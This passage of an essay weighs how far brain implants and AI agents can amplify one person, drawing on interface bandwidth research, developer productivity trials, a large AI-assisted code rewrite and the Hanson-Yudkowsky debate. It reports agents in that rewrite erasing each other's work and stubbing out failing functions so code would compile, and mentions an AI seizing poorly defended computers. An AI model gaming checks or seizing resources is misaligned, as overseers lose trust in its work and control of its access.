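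Simpler signals have worked. Cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve, and many deaf people can follow speech with them. Jiang cites an experiment in which brain stimulation gave the user of a robotic arm a sense of touch and improved their control of the arm. He also mentions stimulators that treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, though these change the state of the brain without giving the patient any information.

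A decoder only has to find some reliable trace of an attempted finger movement to read it, but engineers who wanted to write piano playing into a beginner's brain would need a pattern that worked in that particular brain. Jiang points out that a pattern copied from a pianist would have to suit the beginner's hands, muscle control, senses and habits of correcting mistakes. He expects stimulation to speed up practice but not replace it, and leaves open whether engineers could write facts or memories directly.

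This gap is serious for anyone who hopes to be amplified. The engineer with forty agents gives short instructions and receives long reports, so most of the information flows to the person, which is the direction where interfaces are weakest.

### Interfaces that spare the skull

Even a good implant would attract few healthy users if it required brain surgery. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* explains that deeper electrodes can damage more tissue, and that scarring weakens the signals over time. So several companies are looking for other ways to connect to the brain.

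Synchron passes a mesh of electrodes through a vein to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, so its surgeons don't open the skull. Because the electrodes stay outside the brain tissue, they pick up a more blurred signal. Paradromics, a competitor, claims that its benchmark is 100 to 200 times faster than Synchron's reported performance, which would put Synchron at 1 or 2 bits per second. Brainfingers, a headband, requires no surgery. Its users managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits per second in the test where the computer mouse scored 4.8 to 6.4. The tests differ, but so far speed has come mostly from placing sensors close to the neurons.

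Merge Labs hopes to change that with ultrasound. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI joined the company's seed round, which Bloomberg put at $252 million, and that Merge Labs wants its technology to be much less invasive than current implants while providing more bandwidth. Electrodes detect electrical signals, whereas ultrasound sends sound waves into tissue. Fox News explains that ultrasound can produce images or, at other settings, alter the activity of neurons. Doctors already use focused ultrasound to treat Parkinson's disease.

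The established ultrasound method detects spikes only indirectly, by tracking blood flow, which rises where neurons are active. Blood flow lags behind that activity by a second or more, which makes a fast link harder. Buntz (2025), in *Altman’s rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams*, links Merge Labs to Mikhail Shapiro, a Caltech engineer known for "acoustic reporters", genetic modifications that make cells visible to ultrasound. Reporters in neurons might give a quicker or more precise signal, but people would have to accept genetic changes to their brain cells. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes the company as a research lab with a long-term mission. It still only hopes to build an ultrasound link, whereas people already use Neuralink's electrodes every day.

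### Does the brain have more to send?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that healthy people would gain little from implants even if the engineering improved. Their eyes already take in roughly ten million bits per second, and a large part of the brain interprets what they see. Readers are limited by how quickly they can understand a page, so an implant that delivered text faster wouldn't help.

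Bostrom also doubted that implants could pass thoughts between minds or download them from a computer. Computers can exchange files because they share standard formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing things. He argued that if a brain could gradually learn to interpret signals from an implant, we could present the same signals as patterns on a screen or as sounds and avoid the operation.

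Zheng and Meister make the corresponding case about output. Meister told The Transmitter that one can think of their measure as the number of yes-or-no decisions a person can make in a second. An advanced typist produces two words, or 10 characters, a second, which is 10 bits per second at one bit per character. The typist's fingers could be limiting that rate, so Zheng and Meister also looked for tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it.

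Blindfolded speedcubing suggests that hands are not what slows people down. The player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves the cube from memory. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. In a record solve, the player inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, and took a little longer to solve it. If hands were the limit, we would expect inspection to take far less time than solving. Memory champions reach similar rates. One memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or 18 bits per second, and another memorised binary digits at about 5 bits per second.

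People feel that far more is going on inside them than they can say. Zheng and Meister call this the "Musk illusion". At 10 bits per second, a person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second. The thoughts come one at a time, but the person feels able to have them all at once. They predict that even through a direct link, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead.

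Part of the dispute about this figure is over how to count. Their own table runs from about 5 bits per second, for memorising digits, to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It gives 39 for speech in 17 languages, although they estimate a presenter's speech at 13. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) attributes the difference to the unit researchers count, with the sounds of speech giving about 39 and words about 13. *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words* (2026) shows that the number also depends on how well a statistical model predicts the next unit. A model that uses more of the context may need fewer bits for the same sentence. Ten bits per second is therefore a rough figure for a range of about 5 to 50.

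Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the figure leaves out most of what the nervous system does. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises their published comment, in which they accept the limit for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say uses most neurons and carries most of a person's information. The New York Times (2024) also reports that Sauerbrei accepts the estimate for conscious tasks.

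This objection matters if someone wants to use a robotic hand as skilfully as their own, but much less for the engineer, because her instructions to the agents are deliberate.

Angle, the head of Paradromics, replies on behalf of the industry in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, assuming 14 groups of joints, ten positions for each and ten readings a second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10). But this is the information an observer would need to record the posture, and nobody chooses the position of each joint separately ten times a second.

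Angle argues more convincingly that recording has to be detailed even when the message is short. A speed camera, for example, needs a sharp photograph to read a number plate, even though the plate is only a few characters long. But his main complaint is that Zheng and Meister ignore experience. They suggest that a computer could describe the scene aloud to a blind person, and that a paralysed person could tell a robot to bring a beer. Angle answers that people who have lost their sight want to see their children's faces, and that many paralysed people want to move an arm themselves.

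He is surely right about that, and it's a good reason to build better implants, but it doesn't show that they would make anyone superhuman. Angle writes that if we cared only about getting tasks done, the data rates of present implants would already be enough for us to abandon our bodies.

Jiang identifies the weakest point in the case for a low limit, which is that researchers have measured the rate from the behaviour of people using their bodies on set tasks. The brain could carry a faster stream of plans or meanings that these measurements miss. He considers the question open but gives a biological reason to doubt that such a stream exists. Mammal brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution while their rhythms stayed much the same, possibly because the brain has to keep time with muscles that haven't sped up. Thought orders of magnitude faster than movement would need timing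 that the brain never evolved.

Inspecting the cube supports this, since it requires hardly any movement. Still, the evidence fits a limit of 40 or 50 bits per second about as well as a limit of 10. At 40, a perfect link could carry a person's words about four times as fast as an advanced typist can type them. That would be useful, but it's a much smaller gain than the orders of magnitude Musk has talked about.

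### The most a faster link could save

Suppose we ignore this limit and imagine a link that takes no time at all. Let s be the share of a task's time that goes on input and output. Without that share, the task takes 1 − s of its former time, so the speed-up is at most

1 / (1 − s)

If s is the share of a task's time that the link speeds up, a perfect link would make the task 1 / (1 − s) times as fast. That is about 1.4 times for s = 0.3 and about 6.7 times for s = 0.85. If the link is only k times faster, the speed-up is 1 / (1 − s + s/k). With s = 0.3, a link ten times faster makes the task 1.37 times as fast, which is close to the limit for a perfect link.

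Licklider's figure of 0.85 for clerical preparation is far too high here, because an ordinary computer can now do most of that work without a brain link. If a programmer types for 20 minutes of every hour, s for typing is one third, so eliminating typing time would make her at most 1.5 times as fast. She also thinks while she types, so she wouldn't save all 20 minutes.

The direction of the traffic matters too. *Leverage Laws* (2026), which models work between people and AI agents, separates the time a person spends on telling the agent things from the time spent on taking in its answers:

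t = αI / ρ_in + (1 − α)I / ρ_out

Here I is the total information exchanged, in bits, and α is the share that goes from person to agent. The rate from person to agent is ρ_in, and the rate from agent to person is ρ_out.

Suppose the engineer types 200 words of instructions and then reads 4,000 words of reports. At one bit per character, she sends 1,000 bits and receives 20,000. Typing at 10 bits per second takes her 100 seconds, and reading at 20 bits per second, or 240 words a minute, takes 1,000 seconds. An implant that sent her instructions instantly would cut the exchange from 1,100 seconds to 1,000, making it 1.1 times as fast. To eliminate the reading time too, an implant would have to put the reports into her mind already understood, and nobody knows how to do that.

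### Could an implant do more than carry messages?

The ceiling applies to a person who keeps doing the same task in the same way, with the same mind. An implant could get past it by changing any of the three.

The most realistic way for a brain link to raise the limit is probably to change how people work. Tetris players rotate a piece on the screen because that is quicker than rotating it mentally. If pressing the button took two seconds, they would rotate it in their heads. Similarly, an implant that let people query a computer in a few milliseconds might lead them to hand over many small steps of thought that aren't worth typing out today. This is the best argument for tight coupling, but the implant trials have mostly measured pointing and text, so we can't tell from them whether people would work this way or how much better their results would be.

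Extra memory could help in a way that faster typing would not. An engineer who could keep a whole program in mind might notice at once that a rule for handling errors was wrong.

Some small-scale experiments have improved memory with implants. Bostrom describes one in which rats had to remember which of two levers to press. A processor learned how activity in one part of the hippocampus, a region the brain needs to form memories, normally produced activity in the next part. When the researchers blocked the natural connection, the device could replace it. The device could also make a rat remember better than usual by sending an especially clear version of the pattern of activity.

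Robert Hampson and colleagues tried a related method on people in 2018. The volunteers were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. The team recorded the activity that went with successful memory for pictures and derived a pattern from it for each patient. They then stimulated the hippocampus with that pattern while the patient studied new pictures. Recall improved by roughly a third.

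A third is a substantial improvement, especially for patients whose illness often damages memory. But the pattern came from the patient's own brain, and the pictures came in through their eyes. The device helped people store what they had seen, without giving them a larger memory or any knowledge they hadn't acquired in the usual way.

The largest gain would come from a new kind of thought, such as following many lines of thought at once. The engineer now reads forty reports one after another. The ceiling is based on a fixed time for this work, but that time would shrink if she could take in all forty together at her normal speed. Meister told Scientific American that almost nothing is known about why people can't do this. So nobody can rule it out, but there's no known part of the brain where a device could add a second train of thought.

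Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, suggests adding brain organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, to a person's brain. In his mathematical model, a machine connected to a person can grow without limit, but the person can vet only as much as their brain can process. If the organoids joined up with the person's brain, they would raise the amount the person could vet. The model is not based on data. It assumes that the new tissue would add to the person's capacity for judgement, which an experiment would have to show, and that larger organoids would pose a greater risk to the person's identity.

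People can get more done per bit without surgery. The user of Zheng and Meister's robot needs to say only "sip beer" if the robot can predict the rest of what the user wants, and could say even less if it predicted better.

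## How much do computers amplify one person today?

Chess has the longest record of people and computers working on the same problem. In his 1993 essay, Vinge suggested that tournaments should allow human-computer teams. Programs already played better than almost everyone, and he wanted to know how a person could use one to play even better.

In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, played Veselin Topalov in a match of "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer during the game. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games, but with computers they drew 3–3. The computers caught both players' tactical mistakes, so Kasparov's better calculation no longer gave him an advantage.

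In 2005, the first of a series of online "freestyle" chess tournaments allowed any combination of people and machines. Two amateurs with three computers won it, beating teams of strong grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). The stronger amateur, Steven Cramton, had a rating of 1685. A player rated D points below an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)) points per game, so Cramton alone could expect about one point from 200 games against a grandmaster rated 2600.

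Computers playing without people did worse. Hydra, a purpose-built chess computer, entered in versions with 16 and 32 processors, and both were eliminated before the quarter-finals (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). The amateurs' three computers never competed on their own, but the two men probably added a good deal.

Two years later the gap was smaller. A 32-processor machine playing alone finished first of 112 participants in a qualifying event, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It came sixth in the final. The winners were Vasik Rajlich, a chess programmer, and his wife Iweta, an international master (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

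It's hard to say exactly when people stopped adding strength, partly because the organisers stopped testing it when they barred fully automatic play from the seventh tournament on. They said that such play caused too many problems and defeated the spirit of the event. In ChessBase's *Eighth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament with $16,000 prize fund*, they still considered a person with a machine "considerably stronger than pure engines". But engines kept improving, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned by playing against itself, beat the leading conventional engine over 100 games without losing one. By then, few people could expect to improve on a top engine's move in an ordinary game.

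The likely reason is that people had been supplying what the engines lacked. They chose openings, planned further ahead than the engines could search, and picked a move when two engines disagreed. As the engines' mistakes became rarer and harder to spot, a person who overruled an engine was increasingly likely to be wrong. Someone using a chess engine today plays far better than any unaided human, but the engine would play just as well without them.

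### When the pair loses to the machine

The same thing happens outside chess. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people did alone, an AI system did alone, and the two did together. The paper compared each pair with whichever of the two was better alone.

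On average, the pairs did worse than the better party working alone. The difference was −0.23 in Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average pair would stand at about the 41st percentile of the better party's scores. The pairs usually beat people working alone, but those people would often have done better still by leaving the task to the AI.

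Human-AI pairs tended to gain when the person alone was better at the task than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. They also did better at creating content than at making decisions. In one experiment, an AI alone identified fake reviews with 73 per cent accuracy. People alone were less accurate, and when they made the final decision with the AI's help, the result was still less accurate than the AI's own.

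This is easy to see with a yes-or-no question, where overruling the machine corrects a wrong answer but spoils a right one. A person therefore improves the result only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases they overrule. If someone overrules 20 answers in every 100 at random, the machine will on average have been right in 14.6 of those cases and wrong in 5.4, so accuracy falls from 73 per cent to about 64. To improve the result, the person has to know when to distrust the machine, which is difficult for someone who is worse at the task.

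A 2024 trial in medicine fits this pattern. Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult cases to diagnose. Those who could use the language model GPT-4 scored a median of 76 per cent, against 74 for those with only conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 made little difference, even though the model alone scored about 16 points more than the doctors who worked without it.

All of this evidence comes from cases where a person and a machine consider the same question and then produce one answer. An engineer with forty agents instead divides up a large job, so she doesn't have to compete with them on every part. The experiments in the meta-analysis also ended before such agents were in common use.

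### A trial that developers wouldn't join

Randomised trials of software developers come closer to her situation. METR, a non-profit institute that evaluates AI systems, ran one from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they already knew, according to *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* (2026). For each task, METR randomly chose whether the developer could use AI. The same people worked with and without AI, so differences in their skill did not distort the comparison.

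Sixteen developers working in code they knew very well took 19 per cent longer to finish tasks with AI. They still thought it was speeding them up, as Bowley (2026) notes in *METR’s developer productivity research*. That's a good reason to distrust anyone's impression of how much faster they have become, even when they report enormous gains. But the sample was small, and it was hard for a tool that didn't know the code to help developers who did.

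METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. It reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that more developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that probably gained most, so METR considered its estimate a likely lower bound. Some readers concluded from the results that AI sped developers up by 18 per cent, but Bowley points out that METR did not conclude this. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

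People might refuse to work without AI because they find it more pleasant, even if it doesn't make them faster, and the first trial showed that they can misjudge their own speed. Still, it's hard to believe that so many would hold back tasks rather than do them without a tool that was slowing them down by a fifth.

Timing single tasks also misses the gain from running several at once, which METR raised in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). If each task takes 50 per cent longer with agents but the developer runs five at a time, the developer finishes 3.3 times as many tasks in a week.

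### A company sets out to double its output

Counting finished work over months avoids this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to check, and merging it adds those changes to the program.

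At the company that He and colleagues studied, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3 in the tenth month, or 2.09 times as many. Other things changed at the company over the same period, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among other developers whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate of the gain from AI is 1.46 times. About 12 per cent came as soon as a developer started using the tools, and the rest built up with use.

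The method is open to question because developers chose for themselves when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods compare each developer only with colleagues who hadn't started yet. They give average gains of 14 and 18 per cent, but neither is statistically significant by the usual test. He and colleagues argue that both methods understate a gain that grows with use. They are more confident that there was a gain than about its size.

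People apparently didn't meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But longer code isn't necessarily more useful, and He and colleagues didn't measure how useful the extra code was.

Conditions at the company were also close to ideal for AI. It put no limit on what developers could spend on the tools, and the average monthly bill per developer rose from $42 to $856 in nine months. AI raised output by about 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. The older repositories are more like those in METR's first trial, which may explain some of the difference between the two studies.

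### From lines of code to software that people use

A merged pull request still isn't a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, through to release. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because by the time of the study many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool in the study: tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

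| What the developer produced | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The developers wrote 17 times as much code but released 30 per cent more software, and even that 30 per cent may overstate the benefit to everyone else. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any, and more of the new apps had hardly any users.

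The evidence is observational, and people may adopt a tool just when they have a lot of code to write. Demirer and colleagues tested for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI. They couldn't measure quality directly, and their data leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use. Software may also take a while to find users, in which case the later figures will improve.

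They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the output of one stage multiplies by A while human effort at the next stage stays the same, the next stage's output multiplies by

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how much the next stage depends on the input it receives, and σ is how easily more of that input can make up for a lack of human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. If θ is 0.5, for example, doubling the code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent. Multiplying the code by 17 raises it by 26 per cent, and so does an unlimited supply. The same limit applied to Licklider's 15 hours of thinking, but a project now faces several such limits in a row.

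### Who reads the code?

Review is the best documented of these limits. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number but reviewers only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company coped largely by having people check less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that got at least one written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

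Open-source projects have moved the same way. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that when contributors wrote pull requests with AI, they closed most of them without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations that develop AI, someone other than the contributor reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, but fewer than 30 per cent of those from "fleet operators", the contributors who run many agents. Others reviewed only about 50 per cent of the same contributors' pull requests in early 2024, before such agents existed, so the contributors' habits explain part of the gap.

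It is less clear whether AI-generated code takes more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code. He et al. found no extra rounds, but AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging.

The share of changes that the company later had to undo stayed flat, so quality has not obviously collapsed. That is mildly reassuring, although this measure misses faults that take a year to appear or that nobody traces to their cause. The flat share may also mean that much of the old reviewing found little, in which case companies could safely drop some of it and keep more of the gain.

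The limit from coordination is harder to measure. A release usually has to wait until many people's changes work together, and someone has to decide what belongs in it. Writing one part of a program in an hour instead of a day doesn't help much if another part isn't ready until Friday. Demand is also a limit, because a developer who makes ten apps instead of one is still competing for the same amount of customers' time.

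### Eleven days with 64 agents

The most impressive documented case of one person's output avoided nearly all of these limits. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun, the JavaScript tool he created, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had suffered from memory faults of a kind that Rust largely prevents. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that he merged the new version, which passed every test, 11 days after he started.

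He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and had it write up the answers as a guide. Then he did a trial on three of the 1,448 files. One agent translated a file, two others looked for mistakes in the translation, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers saw only the changed code and had instructions to assume it was wrong. Once this worked, he ran the process on all the files, with up to 64 agents at a time.

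The first complete translation didn't run. The compiler, which turns code into a working program, found about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided up and fixed. They then worked through Bun's own tests, which make over a million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23.

Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. Three engineer-years of work in 11 days is a ratio of about 100 to one. The AI usage would have cost around $165,000 at public prices.

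There are good reasons to treat this ratio with caution. Anthropic had bought Bun the previous December, so Sumner was describing his employer's product, and he used a version of Claude that the public couldn't yet buy. The three engineer-years are his own guess. The 11 days exclude later work, including 11 rounds of security review and repairs to 19 faults known to have come from the translation. Counting from the start of the work to the day he published his account gives 66 days and lowers the ratio to about 17. Other members of the team also worked on Bun during that time, so even 17 may be too high.

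On the other hand, his guess could be too low. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take two years, because people keep adding features to the old program and the new version has to catch up. An 11-day rewrite leaves little time for that, so the speed removed much of the coordination.

Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version of Bun since June. The programmer Willison (2026) checked his copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number newer than any public release. Sumner also reports that the new Bun fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

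Rewriting Bun was unusually well suited to this. The old program specified what the new one should do, the tests replaced much of the human review, and the product already had millions of users. In Ashby's terms, each passing test is like a dial that clicks when its digit is right. Most valuable work has no such tests. A company designing a new product or a minister reforming the tax system can't run a million checks to see how close they are to succeeding.

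### Would it have worked without Sumner?

The removal test here is to suppose that Sumner had left after setting the goal of translating Bun into Rust. Two minutes into the full run, the agents began to use commands that hid or erased each other's unsaved work, and he had to forbid them. Later, when he asked the agents to make every part of the program compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. They stopped within a few hours after he added a rule for the reviewing agents. He also read the agents' output for most of the 11 days, and when he found a fault, he usually changed the instructions instead of the code.

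Without him, the agents would probably have wasted a lot of effort and might never have finished. By that measure, they amplified him and did not automate his job. But nobody ran the agents without him, so we don't know how much he contributed. The tests would eventually have exposed the empty functions, and better agents might then have fixed them. His corrections were also short and easy to reuse, so if somebody builds them into the next version of the tool, the next person to translate a program will have less to add.

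People made most of their contribution to the translation before it began, when Sumner and his colleagues spent five years writing the program and its tests. The removal test doesn't count that work, but someone who had the same agents and no existing program or tests would have a much smaller advantage.

### How far above an unaided expert?

For a large, well-tested translation, one expert with agents did between ten and a hundred times as much as the same expert could have done by hand in the same time. That range is a judgement based on one case and one man's estimate. For ordinary programming at a company, the measured gain is about 1.1 to 2 times, and it shrinks to about 1.3 times by the time the software is released. In chess and some kinds of diagnosis, a person coupled to a computer can perform much better than an unaided expert, but the person adds little to the computer's performance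 or even makes it worse.

Sumner's case fits Vinge's category of weak superhumanity. Three good engineers could have written the same program in a year, but not in 11 days. Hiring a hundred engineers wouldn't have helped, because most of them would have spent the 11 days learning how Bun works and getting in each other's way. For this kind of job, one person with agents can already finish faster than any team without them. Other people with the same agents could do it too, but in May 2026 very few had access to the model Sumner used.

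## Could an early lead in amplification become permanent?

Sumner's lead over other programmers depended partly on a model they couldn't buy yet. A lead like that ends when the model goes on sale, unless the leader has used the time to get further ahead. Engelbart planned to do this through recursive improvement, in which his laboratory would use its own tools to build better ones.

In 1968 Engelbart demonstrated the mouse in public for the first time, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing, to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. But in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and his team dispersed. Although nearly everyone who uses a computer now uses something his laboratory pioneered, being first gave the laboratory no lasting advantage.

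### The company that keeps its tools to itself

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson used this history in a blog debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. He said one tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Sometimes the links form a circle, in which A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the circle is short and the links are strong, all the tools in it can improve very quickly.

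Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that has found a promising circle of tools that improve one another and wants millions from a venture capitalist to develop it. The company may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements and use them to make its own developers more productive. It will stay hidden until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries and "take over the world". Hanson asked his readers what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

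Engelbart was the nearest real case Hanson knew of. By 1962 he understood that computer tools were unusually good at improving one another. He knew in some detail what they would look like, and he led a skilled team for years. If a head start in a powerful general technology were enough, his team should have had a decent chance of overtaking everyone else. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson concludes that it came nowhere near this. The tools didn't seem to make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools.

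Hanson argued that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that a trip forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much. On this view, UberTool's secrecy would be self-defeating, because it would shut out most of the people who could improve the tools. Hanson asked why anyone who found UberTool implausible should expect a small team of AIs to manage the same thing.

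Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was not recursive enough, because the brains using the tools stayed the same. If Engelbart expected easier editing to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would be 2 per cent. Good sentences, arguments and ideas for the next tool come from parts of the brain that a text editor doesn't change. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a 50 per cent improvement leads to a further 10 per cent and then 1 per cent, making the team 1.67 times as productive as before, in a world with perhaps a thousand times as many brains as the team.

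His second reason was that a small team produces very little of the progress it relies on. If it creates 1 per cent of that progress and becomes 50 per cent better at its work, its progress speeds up by half a per cent. A group would have to do most of the work behind its own progress to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this might be possible if the tool were a mind and could take over more and more of the thinking.

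### Why did Engelbart's loop stop?

Hanson and Yudkowsky both held that outsiders did most of the work on Engelbart's tools, but they disagreed about whether a different kind of tool could change that.

The later history of computing supports the part they agreed on. Engineers design new chips on computers that contain older chips, and programmers use programming tools to write better tools. So the feedback loop that Engelbart saw was real, and it continued for decades with ordinary human brains in it. But it involved a whole industry, and the gains spread to almost everyone. Unchanged brains didn't stall the industry, so they can't alone explain why his laboratory stalled. They may explain why the industry's progress didn't run away.

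Some recent evidence on Hanson's small insights comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder, contributors made training 33 times as fast in 82 steps. That is an average of about 4.4 per cent per step. METR estimated that each 1 per cent took roughly 16 hours of human work, mostly on ideas that failed, though it called the figure very uncertain.

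Hanson would expect this, but it doesn't follow that such progress needs many people. At 16 hours of work per 1 per cent improvement, the whole 33-fold gain would take one person about 5,600 hours, or a little under three years of full-time work. Someone whose agents could reliably find small improvements might need the wider community less. So far agents have contributed little to this contest, although METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to spend on it. The models started from a late, heavily optimised version, after the easier improvements had been made.

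Both explanations mostly leave out money. Engelbart's laboratory depended on sponsors, and it would have shrunk when they left, no matter how good its tools were. We can't tell from one laboratory which of these plausible causes mattered most. But his case is evidence against the idea that foresight and a head start are enough for a permanent lead.

### How strongly must ability feed ability?

The disagreement is easier to see in a simple growth model:

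dA/dt = cA^k

Here A is ability, t is time and c sets the general pace. The exponent k means that 1 per cent more ability makes improvement about k per cent faster. In this example, c = 1 and two rivals work separately. The leader starts with A = 2 and the other with A = 1.

| k | Ability at time t, starting from A₀ | Leader's ability divided by rival's | Time for the rival to reach 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
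| 1/2 | (√A₀ + t/2)² | Falls from 2 to 1.14 by t = 10 | 0.83 |
| 1 | A₀eᵗ | Stays at 2 | 0.69 |
| 2 | A₀ / (1 − A₀t) | Grows without limit as t approaches 0.5 | 0.5 |

With k = 1/2, the leader reaches about 41 by t = 10 and the rival reaches 36. The gap has grown from 1 to 5, but the leader is now only 14 per cent better than the rival, down from twice as good at the start. With k = 1, the leader remains twice as good for ever. With k = 2, the leader's ability becomes infinite at t = 0.5, when the rival has just reached the leader's starting point. In practice, some limit outside the equation, such as the supply of chips or electricity, would stop the growth before then.

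In all three cases the rival follows the same path as the leader, a fixed time behind. With k = 2, the rival's ability would become infinite at t = 1, half a unit of time after the leader's. If both run into the same limit, the rival catches up. So even explosive growth gives a permanent lead only if the leader uses the interval to stop the rival from following.

Hanson and Yudkowsky listed factors that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead, and some concern this interval. The first to arrive gains more if a resource is worth much more than the effort of seizing and defending it. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defends them against other AIs.

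Leaks help the rival, as when staff change jobs or competitors buy a product and study it. Suppose that in each unit of time the rival gains a fraction ℓ of the difference between the leader's ability and its own, on top of what it achieves by itself. With k = 1/2, the lead shrinks even without leaks, and leaks make it shrink faster. With k = 1, the lead would last without leaks, but any steady leak eventually wears it away. If ℓ = 0.1, for example, the leader is only 1.2 times as good as the rival by t = 10.

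With k = 2, the same leak doesn't stop the rival from falling further behind. The rival gains on the leader proportionally only while its own ability is below ℓ. Since it starts at 1, a leak of 0.1 is never enough, and even a leak of 1.5 helps it gain only until its ability reaches 1.5. After that, the leak would have to get faster for the rival to keep up. But a rival who copies everything the leader has is level with the leader from then on, whatever k is.

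Hanson thought leaks of knowledge explained why farming and industry had much less one-sided outcomes than earlier innovations. One form of life seems to have eliminated all trace of any other on Earth, whereas farmers and manufacturers could learn from their competitors, and shared standards made this easier. Yudkowsky pointed out that people leak less when they believe the first to arrive takes everything. Engelbart had little reason to hide the mouse from fellow scientists, but a company like UberTool would hide nearly everything if it really expected to take over the world.

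### Waiting for a person

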